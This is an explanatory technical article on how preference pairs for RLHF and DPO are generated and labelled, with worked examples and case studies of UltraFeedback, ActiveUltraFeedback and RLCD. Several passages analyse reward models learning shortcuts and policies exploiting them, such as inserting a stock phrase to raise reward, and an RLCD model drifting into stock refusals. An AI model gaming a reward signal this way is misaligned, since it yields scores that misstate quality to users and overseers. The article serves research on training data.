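# Mismatches between the objective used to generate responses and the one used to rate them

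## How preference data separates writing from rating

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons between answers. Each request in a preference dataset comes with a preference pair, which is two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. The method was developed as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people marked the answers. Most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, in which a strong language model rates answers that other models wrote.

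Preference data is made in two steps, writing answers and then rating them, and the instructions for the two steps often differ. A model might write one answer when told to be scrupulously honest and another when told to be as helpful as possible, and a second model then scores both for helpfulness alone. In other cases nobody scores the answers, and the developer marks one as chosen because a larger model wrote it. Either way, the label partly reflects how the answer was produced, so a model trained on these labels may learn signs of how answers were produced instead of what makes them good.

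### From request to trained model

The process starts with a request, x, such as a question about how to lower a heating bill. A language model samples an answer, y, under a generation condition, c, which is everything besides the request that shaped the answer: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any principle or persona in it, and the model itself.

A rating criterion, q, such as helpfulness, honesty or passing a test, then determines which of the two answers is labeled y⁺ (chosen) and which is labeled y⁻ (rejected). A person, a program or an LLM judge may apply q. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers in words.

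Developers then fit a reward model, r(x, y), to the labelled pairs. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a request x and an answer y. Finally, they train the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, r scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

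Answers are on-policy data if they come from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from another model, an earlier version or a different prompt. The distinction matters because a reward model may learn from off-policy answers and then be used to score on-policy ones.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) defines the inputs to r as x and y, and r usually receives nothing else. If the system prompt required extreme caution, r receives the cautious answer without the prompt that explains it. If the raters cared only about honesty, r has to infer that from the pattern of labels. There are partial exceptions for q. An LLM judge's prompt includes the criterion, and the reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) predicts five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, which developers can weight as they like, but neither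 the judge nor this reward model receives c.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to fit r goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ as an answer to x. The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

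loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two points. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that the objective needs only pairs in the right order, not absolute rewards. It also warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, since a labeller may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

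The subtraction cancels any feature that both answers share, so such a feature cannot lower the loss. A feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers lowers the loss even if it has nothing to do with q. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without making an answer better. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a training method against shortcuts, lists the familiar ones: length, formatting, markers of confidence, and template-like phrases.

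### Three relations between c and the label

The room for shortcuts depends on how c relates to the label. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts preference datasets along similar lines, by whether both answers come from one source and whether a reward model or a fixed rule assigns the label.

In the simplest arrangement, c is the same for both answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has a model write several answers to each request, uses an LLM judge to score them, and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. The model's habits appear in both answers and mostly cancel. Length may not cancel, so the developers also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. This arrangement also includes methods that sample every answer under one deliberately bad prompt, filter the results, and then train with that prompt removed or changed. Their mismatch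 is between the sampling prompt and the training prompt, and it does not affect comparisons among the answers.

In other cases, c varies but the rater ignores it. This is true of UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models under several principles, and of most pools of off-policy answers. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, a single judge scored 6.2 million answers from a pool of models on four aspects, with a separate request for each aspect. The four scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so together they came close to measuring a single criterion.

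A label can still depend on c even when the rater ignores c. Huang and Goyal collected one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 requests, then used a reward model to choose between them. Roughly 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma, so anything that identifies Gemma's prose predicts the label about 70% of the time.

The generation condition c fully determines the label when developers label by construction, which means they assign labels from c without anyone reading the answers. RLCD assigns labels based on which of two opposed prompts produced each answer. In Self-Taught Evaluators and much of the LLMBar test set, the rejected answer is one that a model wrote for a different instruction. Other datasets pair a stronger model with a weaker one and label each answer by which model wrote it. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM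 3, the chosen answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

Such a rule is only as accurate as the guess behind it. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) checked one such guess, using a plain and a verbose variant of the prompt. An LLM judge preferred the plain answer on 54.2% of requests and the verbose one on 19.9%, with the rest tied, so always marking the verbose answer as chosen would have matched the judge about one time in five. The developers used measured scores instead, but then also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. As a result, length perfectly predicts the label in their final pairs. This requirement is the opposite of the LLM-jp-4 filter, and it shows that a shortcut can be introduced after the rating as well as before it.

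Huang and Goyal trained the same small models with DPO on each kind of data. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training pairs | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both answers from the model itself, rated | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both answers from Mistral, rated | 15.5 | 19.4 |
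| Gemma against Mistral, rated | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the answers are identical and only the labels differ. Fixing the label hurt performance, badly for the smaller model. Of the eight benchmark scores that Huang and Goyal report for these two models, four for each, six fell below the model's starting point with the fixed label. The chosen answers also contained more emojis than the rejected ones, and the trained model's output reflected such differences in style.

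The advantage of a shared source is harder to judge from the table. Pairs from Mistral alone did about as well as rated pairs from two models, so much of the gain in the second row probably comes from the answers being on-policy. The sampling also favored the single-source pairs, which were the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed pairs had one sample from each model.

### A shortcut in numbers

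Models can be identified by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of one model family, against 25% for guessing, and different sampling settings of a single model were almost indistinguishable. The classifier was trained to tell models apart, so extending the result to system prompts is an inference, though a modest one, since a system prompt is meant to change how a model writes.

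In an invented example, answers written under one prompt tend to contain the phrase "it is worth checking", which doesn't help the reader. The phrase appears in 90% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, independently. The chosen answer is actually better in 75% of pairs.

A reward model that scores answers only by whether they contain the phrase would predict 90% of the labels, well above the 75% that quality predicts. In 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), the chosen answer has the phrase and the rejected one lacks it, so the model is right. In 1% (0.1 × 0.1), the reverse holds and the model is wrong. In the remaining 18%, both answers have the phrase or neither does, so a random guess is right half the time, which adds the other 9 percentage points.

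The loss widens the gap between the phrase and quality. At best fit, a phrase-only model has an average loss of 0.18 and a quality-only model has 0.56, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. If the two features' errors are independent, the best-fitting model that uses both gives the phrase 4.39 points and better quality 1.10, a ratio of exactly four to one. That model looks excellent because it gets 94.5% of the labels right, but it scores a worse answer above a better one whenever only the worse answer has the phrase.

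When the policy generates the answers, they all come from a single prompt, so the phrase appears equally often in good and bad answers, and the accuracy of judging by the phrase falls to 50%. If the new prompt produces the phrase in 90% of answers, the two-feature model's accuracy drops from 94.5% to 70.5%, which is worse than judging by quality alone. A policy trained against this model can raise its score four times as much by inserting the phrase as by improving the answer.

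More data of the same kind will not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a simplified class of models trained with DPO, which uses the same log-sigmoid loss. A spurious feature gains weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, as the phrase does here, or if it is predictive because it correlates with a feature that matters. Both are properties of the distribution, so a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise.

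They study adding ties as a remedy. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and a coin flip decides which is labeled the winner. In the invented example, adding one tie per original pair would cut a phrase-only model's best weight from 4.39 to 0.94. Some ties have more effect than others, and a tie has none if the model already scores its two answers equally.

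Real reward models show something similar. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them on PRISM, a set of human preferences with answers from 21 models, and found that the identity of the answering model was among the strongest predictors of how a reward model handled a pair. Part of this effect may be legitimate, since the models that scored well were also the ones people liked, but that justification doesn't apply to the invented phrase.

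### What a mismatch is good for

Developers still have reasons to let c vary. For example, NVIDIA drew the answers to each request from several randomly picked models so that the training data would cover a wider range of responses.

Another advantage is that answers written under different conditions are easier to tell apart. On a benchmark category built from hard-to-separate answers, NVIDIA's LLM judges averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the company's reward model reached 87%. When the rater is close to guessing, a prompt that makes the two answers more different can make the labels more reliable. But the added difference also makes the prompt easier to recognise in the text.

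Scoring answers also costs money. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, spent about $10,000 to have GPT-4o do it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the Tülu 3 recipe but skipped the scoring. They marked a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's, and the result matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. This seems at odds with Huang and Goyal's fixed-label result, but the set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Geng and colleagues took both models from the same family, which probably leaves fewer stray differences in style.

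Researchers disagree about what makes such pairs useful for training. Geng and colleagues find that once the chosen answers are not much worse than the trained model's own, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that greater contrast helps mainly because the chosen answers are better. If the second account is right, a developer could get much of the benefit by improving the chosen answers while still generating both answers under one prompt.

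## UltraFeedback: answers written under one principle and scored on four aspects

UltraFeedback deliberately varies the prompt between answers. Four models answer the same request, each under its own principle, and GPT-4 then scores all four answers on the same four aspects. The dataset came out in 2023 and became standard training data for open chat models. The 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr was trained on it, and the developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 built their own preference data in much the same way.

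### Seventeen models and a changing system prompt

For *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Two of these, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, contain questions that invite a false answer. The other four cover a wide range of tasks. One of them, ShareGPT, is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and supplied 20,000 of the instructions. For each instruction, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, an early open model.

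Each model also received a system prompt containing a principle. The paper gives example prompts for four principles: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and "verbalized calibration", an instruction to finish with a confidence level as a percentage. For each principle, the team wrote one prompt by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more like it. Each source of instructions had its own set of principles, from which the team drew at random.

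These prompts are likely to affect the wording of the answers. The honesty prompt tells the model to use words such as "I guess", "probably" and "perhaps" when it is unsure. The calibration prompt asks for a line like "Confidence: 80%", and the helpfulness prompt asks for positive, interesting and engaging content. Someone who knew the prompts could often guess which one was used for an answer.

Cui and colleagues plot the average score on each aspect for each principle and take the plot as evidence that the principles bring out different behaviour. That seems right in general, but the plot is weaker evidence about any single principle. If the honesty prompt was used mostly on trick questions, for example, the answers written under it would score differently even if the prompt had no effect. Comparing principles within one source of questions would avoid this problem.

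The team did take steps against shortcuts that come from the model rather than the prompt. The model pool includes several sizes and versions within a family, such as LLaMA-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the family's style appears in both strong and weak answers.

This probably helps, since Sun and colleagues found different sizes of one model family harder to tell apart than different chat models. It helps less with the GPT models, which scored highest on all four aspects. The pool has no weak GPT model to balance them, so their style still goes with high scores. Drawing the principles at random also helps. Within one source of instructions, GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B were equally likely to get any given principle, so hedging words added by a prompt don't indicate which model wrote the answer.

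### What GPT-4 saw when it scored the answers

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving just over a million scores for 255,864 answers. For each aspect, it received a description of what each score means, followed by the instruction and all four answers together, and it had to give a reason for each score. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer on its own, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

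GPT-4 almost certainly did not receive the principle when it judged the answers. Cui and colleagues describe the scoring prompt as one instruction with all its answers. The critique prompt, which they print in full, takes only the instruction and the answer. They also print the rubric for instruction-following, which doesn't mention a system prompt.

The scores are about as reliable as one person's judgment. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, because ties counted as a third option.

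The aspects overlap more than their names suggest. In an example from the paper, a user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 5 to a long answer with a numbered list from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. It gave its own shorter answer a 4 because that answer could have been more detailed, though the user hadn't asked for detail. A principle that makes a model brief could therefore lower its scores even on an aspect that has little to do with length.

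The writing prompt and the rubric are most closely linked for honesty. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, took their prompts from UltraFeedback and print the honesty rubric in full. The rubric lists "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty, and models given the honesty principle are asked to use those same words.

| The answer is | Score if confident | Score if hedged |
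|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 |
| Slightly wrong | 3 | 4, or 5 if the doubt is specific |
| Seriously wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Entirely wrong | 1 | 2 |

Hedging lowers a correct answer's score by one point and raises a wrong answer's score by at least one. The honesty principle tells the model to be confident about things it knows well. But if a strong model hedges anyway, the principle lowers its honesty score, while a weak model that is often wrong gains from hedging. Hedging is therefore a less reliable way to raise the score than it first appears, at least on this aspect.

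### Showing the rater the system prompt

A rater can also read the system prompt, as the baseline rater does in RMBoost, a later method for generating preference data. If an answer ends with "Confidence: 80%", a rater that has read the calibration prompt can recognise that the developer asked for that line. Without the prompt, the line looks like an addition the user never requested.

Whether the rater should see the principle depends on what the labels are for. Labels used to train a model to obey system prompts have to come from a rater that sees those prompts. UltraFeedback's labels are mostly used to train general chat models, which will answer without the principle, so it makes sense to judge each answer as a user would see it.

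Hiding the principle from the rater also has the advantage of giving the rater the same information as the reward model. If the labels also depended on the system prompt, an answer could win under one prompt and lose under another because of a difference missing from the reward model's input. The drawback is that some answers lose points because the model that wrote them followed its prompt.

### Averaging the four scores

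Cui and colleagues average an answer's four scores and prefer the answer with the higher average. In a made-up example, one model answers under the honesty principle and scores 4 for instruction-following, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness. Another model answers under the helpfulness principle and scores 5, 4, 3 and 5 on the same aspects. Both answers average 4.25, though counting any one aspect twice would break the tie.

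| Aspect counted twice | Honesty answer | Helpfulness answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 4.25 | Neither |
| Instruction-following | 4.2 | 4.4 | Helpfulness answer |
| Truthfulness | 4.4 | 4.2 | Honesty answer |
| Honesty | 4.4 | 4.0 | Honesty answer |
| Helpfulness | 4.0 | 4.4 | Helpfulness answer |

Weighting the aspects equally is also a judgment about what matters, and small changes in the scores can change which answer wins. If GPT-4 had given the helpfulness answer a 4 for honesty instead of a 3, it would have averaged 4.5 and won. The label would then mark it as the better answer, with no record that it was worse on two of the four aspects.

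Four answers make six pairs, so the whole dataset would have about 384,000 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025. Ties probably explain most of the missing 11%, because a tied pair has no chosen answer and presumably drops out.

Their reward model gives close calls less weight. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss with an added margin, m, that grows with the gap between the two averages:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

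If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 when the margin m is close to 0 and 1.31 when m is 1, so pairs with a wide gap in ratings have more effect on training. Standard DPO has no margin, so it treats a win by a quarter of a point the same as a win by three points.

Conflicts as sharp as the one in the invented example are probably uncommon, since the four aspect scores in Apertus 1.5 rose and fell together. When the aspects do conflict, the weights also affect which models' answers are chosen. LLaMA-2-Chat models did well on honesty, for instance, so doubling the weight on honesty would probably put more of their answers, and more of their style, among the chosen answers.

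*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 audit of UltraFeedback, raises a related objection to the version with one chosen and one rejected answer per request. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favour one of them. Safety isn't among the four aspects, so it can affect the average score only indirectly, for example if GPT-4 gives a dangerous answer a lower helpfulness score.

### Average scores against a single overall score

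The dataset contains both the four aspect scores and the overall score from the critique, so Cui and colleagues could compare them. They trained versions of a reward model, UltraRM, from LLaMA-2-13B and tested how often each predicted which of two answers people had preferred; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "other data" in the table consists of three existing sets of human preferences.

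| Training data | WebGPT | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect averages and other data | 65.2 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Overall scores and other data | 62.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Aspect averages alone | 65.1 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 68.4 |

The aspect averages did clearly better only on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions. The WebGPT column is the most informative because the other three test sets come from the same collections as the extra training data, so both mixed versions could learn those tasks directly, regardless of UltraFeedback's scores. Their results on WebGPT depended on what transferred from other data, and the last row suggests that nearly all of that transfer came from UltraFeedback.

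Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Scoring one aspect at a time may be more precise than giving one overall score. GPT-4 also saw all four answers together when it scored the aspects, so it could compare them, but it saw each answer alone when it gave overall scores. Because the two sets of labels differed in both ways, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A third set, with overall scores given to four answers at a time, would have separated the two explanations.

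A bug in the dataset may be a simpler explanation. In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, were preparing to train a model called Notus. They sorted UltraFeedback by the ratings of the chosen answers and found that some had the top overall score of 10 but highly negative critiques. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it as a bug.

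These 2,000 errors affect less than 1% of the answers, but each gives a bad answer a score of 10. The usual recipe marks the highest-scoring of the four answers as chosen and picks the rejected one at random from the rest, so an answer with a false 10 is nearly always marked as chosen. If this happened with all 2,000, about 3% of requests would have a bad answer marked as chosen.

Argilla switched to the average of the aspect scores and otherwise followed Zephyr's DPO method. It reports that the resulting model, Notus, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval and on the LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests, and did about as well on MT-Bench. This agrees with the UltraRM result, but the switch both removed the false 10s and changed the rating criterion. Cui and colleagues don't discuss whether faulty scores also hurt their overall-score version. Until someone repeats the comparison with corrected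 scores, the 3.2-point gap on WebGPT is only modest evidence for scoring aspects separately.

Another experiment in the UltraFeedback paper gives better evidence that UltraRM learned something about quality. They sampled 16 answers to each request from UltraLM-13B, one of the 17 models, and had UltraRM pick the best. GPT-4 then compared UltraLM-13B's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred a single UltraLM-13B sample 76.5% of the time and UltraRM's pick 91.5% of the time. All 16 answers came from the same model, so UltraRM could not have chosen better ones by recognising which model wrote them.

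UltraRM may still have picked up GPT-4's tastes along with its standards, since GPT-4 both wrote the training labels and judged the result. Cui and colleagues argue that UltraRM doesn't simply reward length, but they support this with only one example, in which it preferred a shorter, correct answer to a longer one. More reassuringly, when the team used UltraRM to train UltraLM-13B with reinforcement learning, people gave the resulting model an average win rate of 64.3% over rival models, close to the 67.3% from GPT-4. But on one of the three benchmarks, people gave it 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%.

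### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline in March 2026 with newer models. They kept the random principles, the four aspects and the plain average. Their judge's prompt still omits the principle, with blanks only for the user's request and the answer. The pool grew to 30 open models from 12 families, and every model answers every request. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, is also one of the 30 models that write the answers.

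UltraFeedback dropped verbalized calibration out of concern that the judge would give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. It kept the prompt that asks for "I guess" and "perhaps", although the same concern applies there. The three remaining principles are equally likely to be chosen, so about a third of the answers come from that prompt.

Their appendix swaps the original's honesty and truthfulness examples. The prompt about admitting uncertainty appears under "Truthfulness", and the one about never making up facts appears under "Honesty". Cui and colleagues put admissions of uncertainty under honesty, as does Argilla's copy of the UltraFeedback prompts. If only the names are swapped, the answers and scores are unaffected, because the principles are drawn uniformly and the judge isn't given the principle. But anyone using the names to compare scores by principle would confuse honesty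 with truthfulness.

The new judge scores each answer separately, which gives up the side-by-side comparison that Cui and colleagues thought might help. It replies with a single digit, and the pipeline uses the probability that the judge assigned to every possible digit:

aspect score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

A judge that gives a 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a 4 therefore produces a score of 4.6. In a test on about 61,000 pairs, this method left no ties, while whole-number scores tied 14.7% of the time. It also ranked the preferred answer higher in 76.7% of pairs, compared with 75.4% for whole-number scores. The invented pair at 4.25 would almost never stay tied under this method. The choice between honesty and helpfulness would then depend on a fraction of a point, and the label would not show how small the difference was.

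The larger change is how the pipeline picks two answers out of 30. As labels come in, it trains 20 small reward models. Their average gives a predicted score for each answer, and their disagreement gives a range of uncertainty. One of the new selection methods, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from within its range and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The other new method, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose scores could differ the most within their ranges. An older method, DTS, selects two answers that are both likely to be the best.

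The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model. "Chat model" is the average score on four benchmarks after DPO, and "reward model" is the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| How the pair was picked | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 4.52 | 3.56 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two likely best answers (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
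| Likely best and worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B always chosen over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The original UltraFeedback pairs gave gains of 3.7 and 29.5 points. With the new methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better chat model than 60,000 random pairs. Much of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where DRTS added 25.9 points, but DRTS also added between 5 and 14 points on each of the other three benchmarks.

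The evidence for the reward-model gains is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two new methods with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, slightly below the original dataset's 29.5. Those runs may have used settings chosen for chat models, but they give little reason to think the new pairs train better reward models than the old ones.

These results support Geng and colleagues' disputed claim that contrast matters more than the quality of the chosen answer. DTS had better chosen answers than DRTS but did far worse, apparently because its rejected answers were nearly as good. A pool of only the 15 largest models also did badly, gaining 1.7 points, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest gained 9.0. Neither team reports a run without the principles, so we don't know how much the principles contribute to this variety.

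The easiest way to get a wide gap is to pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but this brings back the link between an answer's label and the model that wrote it, which Cui and colleagues tried to weaken by mixing sizes within model families. When 30 models wrote the answers, the reward models still did about as well as those trained on random pairs. When the same two Qwen models wrote them, the chat model made the largest gain in the table and the reward model made the smallest.

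Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of text that two models from one family produce. A reward model that had only learned to tell the large Qwen model's text from the small one's would fail in the same way, so their benchmark scores fit either explanation.

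## RLCD: the prompt that wrote the answer also decides its label

UltraFeedback varies the prompt between answers but has GPT-4 rate them. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) skips the rating. Its method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, has one model answer the same request twice, once under a prompt that asks for good behaviour and once under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. It always labels the first answer as the chosen one, whatever the two answers contain.

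RLCD is an alternative to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two answers under the same prompt and an LLM judge picks the better one. Two such answers are often about equally good, so a weak judge is close to guessing. In one example, a user wants help spreading a damaging claim about somebody. Both RLAIF answers help, yet the judge gives one a 58% chance of being better. RLCD's chosen answer begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons", while its rejected answer tells the user to go ahead.

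### From one prompt to two

The writer in these experiments is LLaMA, a base model, which means that it has only learned to continue text. Each request is a conversation that breaks off after the word "Assistant:", where the model has to carry on. RLCD makes two versions by adding a short description before the colon:

- **Positive prompt:** "Assistant (harmless response):"
- **Negative prompt:** "Assistant (harmful response):"

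LLaMA continues each version once. Both answers respond to the same request x, and only the generation condition c differs, so y⁺ comes from P(y | x, c⁺) and y⁻ from P(y | x, c⁻). To sharpen the difference, Yang and colleagues also attach the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. In the positive version, the assistant then appears to switch suddenly from harmful to harmless.

RLCD then trains a preference model on the pairs in the usual way. It uses the model's scores as the reward for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

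Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 requests for each. The bare harmless/harmful pair comes from a narrower version of the harmlessness task. The main harmlessness experiment drew at random from 16 pairs, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" against "(harmful, unhelpful response)". They generated the answers with LLaMA models of either 7 or 30 billion parameters, but always trained the 7B model at the end.

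With answers from a 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model to the RLAIF model in 84.8% of harmlessness comparisons and 85.4% of helpfulness comparisons. With answers from a 30B model, the figures fell to 60.3% and 47.8%, and human raters also found the two methods close. GPT-4 consistently preferred RLCD to context distillation, which here means fine-tuning on the positive answers alone.

A control experiment suggests that the positive wording doesn't explain RLCD's advantage. Yang and colleagues used the positive prompt to generate both of RLAIF's answers, and at 7B RLAIF still lost to RLCD by 81.2 to 18.8 on harmlessness. They also rounded the RLAIF judge's probabilities to binary labels, which made no real difference.

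### Two rules for writing the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for choosing a pair of prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. They found that similar wording often deserved more attention than a strong contrast.

Wording the positive and negative prompts similarly helps keep the preference model from learning shortcuts, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the positive prompt described a careful safety officer who weighs every risk and the negative prompt just said "harmful response", the chosen answers would pick up an official tone and a vocabulary of risk, and the preference model could learn to reward that tone and vocabulary. When the prompts differ by only one word, any general effect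 of having a description in brackets appears in both answers and cancels out.

But the rule only controls the wording of the prompts, and a single word in a prompt can change the whole style of the replies. In early experiments, some of the prompts mentioned politeness, and the trained model soon learned to start most of its replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues found this by looking at what the trained model wrote, and they removed many of these mentions. They point out that such openings do make a reply slightly more harmless, so this kind of shortcut is hard to rule out in advance.

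Other signs of the same problem remained. In the 7B harmlessness experiment, 95% of three-word sequences were distinct in a sample of the training pairs, but only 66% were distinct in the RLCD model's output. The RLAIF and context-distilled models stayed above 90%. The repetition therefore appeared during reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues trace it to stock refusals, many of them appropriate. With the narrower prompts about harmlessness alone, the model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation.

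The outline prompts follow the second rule only loosely. One positive prompt includes the phrase "interesting twists and turns", while its negative counterpart includes "a very generic outline". In another pair, the negative prompt contains a complaint that the premise is difficult, followed by a change of subject. All the prompts end in "1.", so the answers begin at the same point, but the prompts in each pair differ in length and tone.

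Huang and Goyal later turned much the same idea into a number, which they call the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

DCRM = ( σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

The ratio's numerator measures the wanted difference between the two answers, using a reward model's scores. The denominator measures their total difference, using e, the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, and p, the gap between their log-probabilities under the model about to be trained. Across many training sets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval.

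The separate parts are more relevant to RLCD. The reward margin alone correlated with the gain at 0.43, while e and p correlated at −0.51 and −0.55. Similarity between the answers therefore predicted the gain at least as well as the reward margin did, which fits Yang and colleagues' advice. This evidence is indirect because Huang and Goyal varied which model wrote the answers and how they picked pairs, but did not test contrasting prompts.

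*EnGRICH* (2026) applies a stricter version of the second rule to editing. Its prompt gives a model an answer and a critique, and tells it to make only the changes specified in the critique, even if that leaves other mistakes uncorrected. If the model obeyed, the original and edited answers would have far fewer unrelated differences than two answers written from scratch.

### Cleaner labels, easier pairs

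In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why labeling answers by the prompt that produced them might work better than having a judge label them. Each answer has a single true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean set by the prompt and a standard deviation of 1. The judge estimates each answer's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the answer with the higher estimate.

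Under RLAIF, both answers have the same average quality, and the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. On close pairs, whose true qualities differ by no more than 0.2, it labels only 52.8% correctly.

RLCD has no judge. If the positive prompt raises the average quality by Δ over the negative prompt, then

P(label is correct) = Φ( Δ / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0 the label is a coin flip, and with Δ = 3 it is right 98% of the time. Construction can even help on close pairs, because an answer from the better prompt is still more likely to be slightly ahead than slightly behind. If the qualities differ by d, the odds that the label is correct are e^(Δd) to 1.

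| In the simplified model | Judge's labels | Constructed labels, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs labelled correctly | 75% | 98% |
| Close pairs labelled correctly | 52.8% | 57.4% |
| Share of pairs that are close | 11% | 1.2% |

The last row shows the drawback of a strong contrast, which nearly eliminates examples near the boundary between two classes. Classifiers usually learn most from those examples. Yang and colleagues accept this because a classifier learns nothing useful from a close pair with a random label. They also suggest weakening the contrast for larger models, whose answers and judgments probably vary less.

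A gap of 3 is much wider than any RLCD achieved. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, agreed with 54% to 74% of RLCD's constructed labels, which would correspond to gaps of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The real judge also did much worse than 75%. For helpfulness at 7B, the measured figures were 68% for construction and 56% for the judge. Fitting the model to those figures gives 51.7% accuracy on close pairs for construction and 50.5% for the judge. Almost all of RLCD's advantage would therefore have to come from pairs that aren't close.

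The model also leaves out style. Its answers differ only in quality, so a preference model has nothing else to learn. The model can show that constructed labels are cleaner, but not whether they encourage shortcuts.

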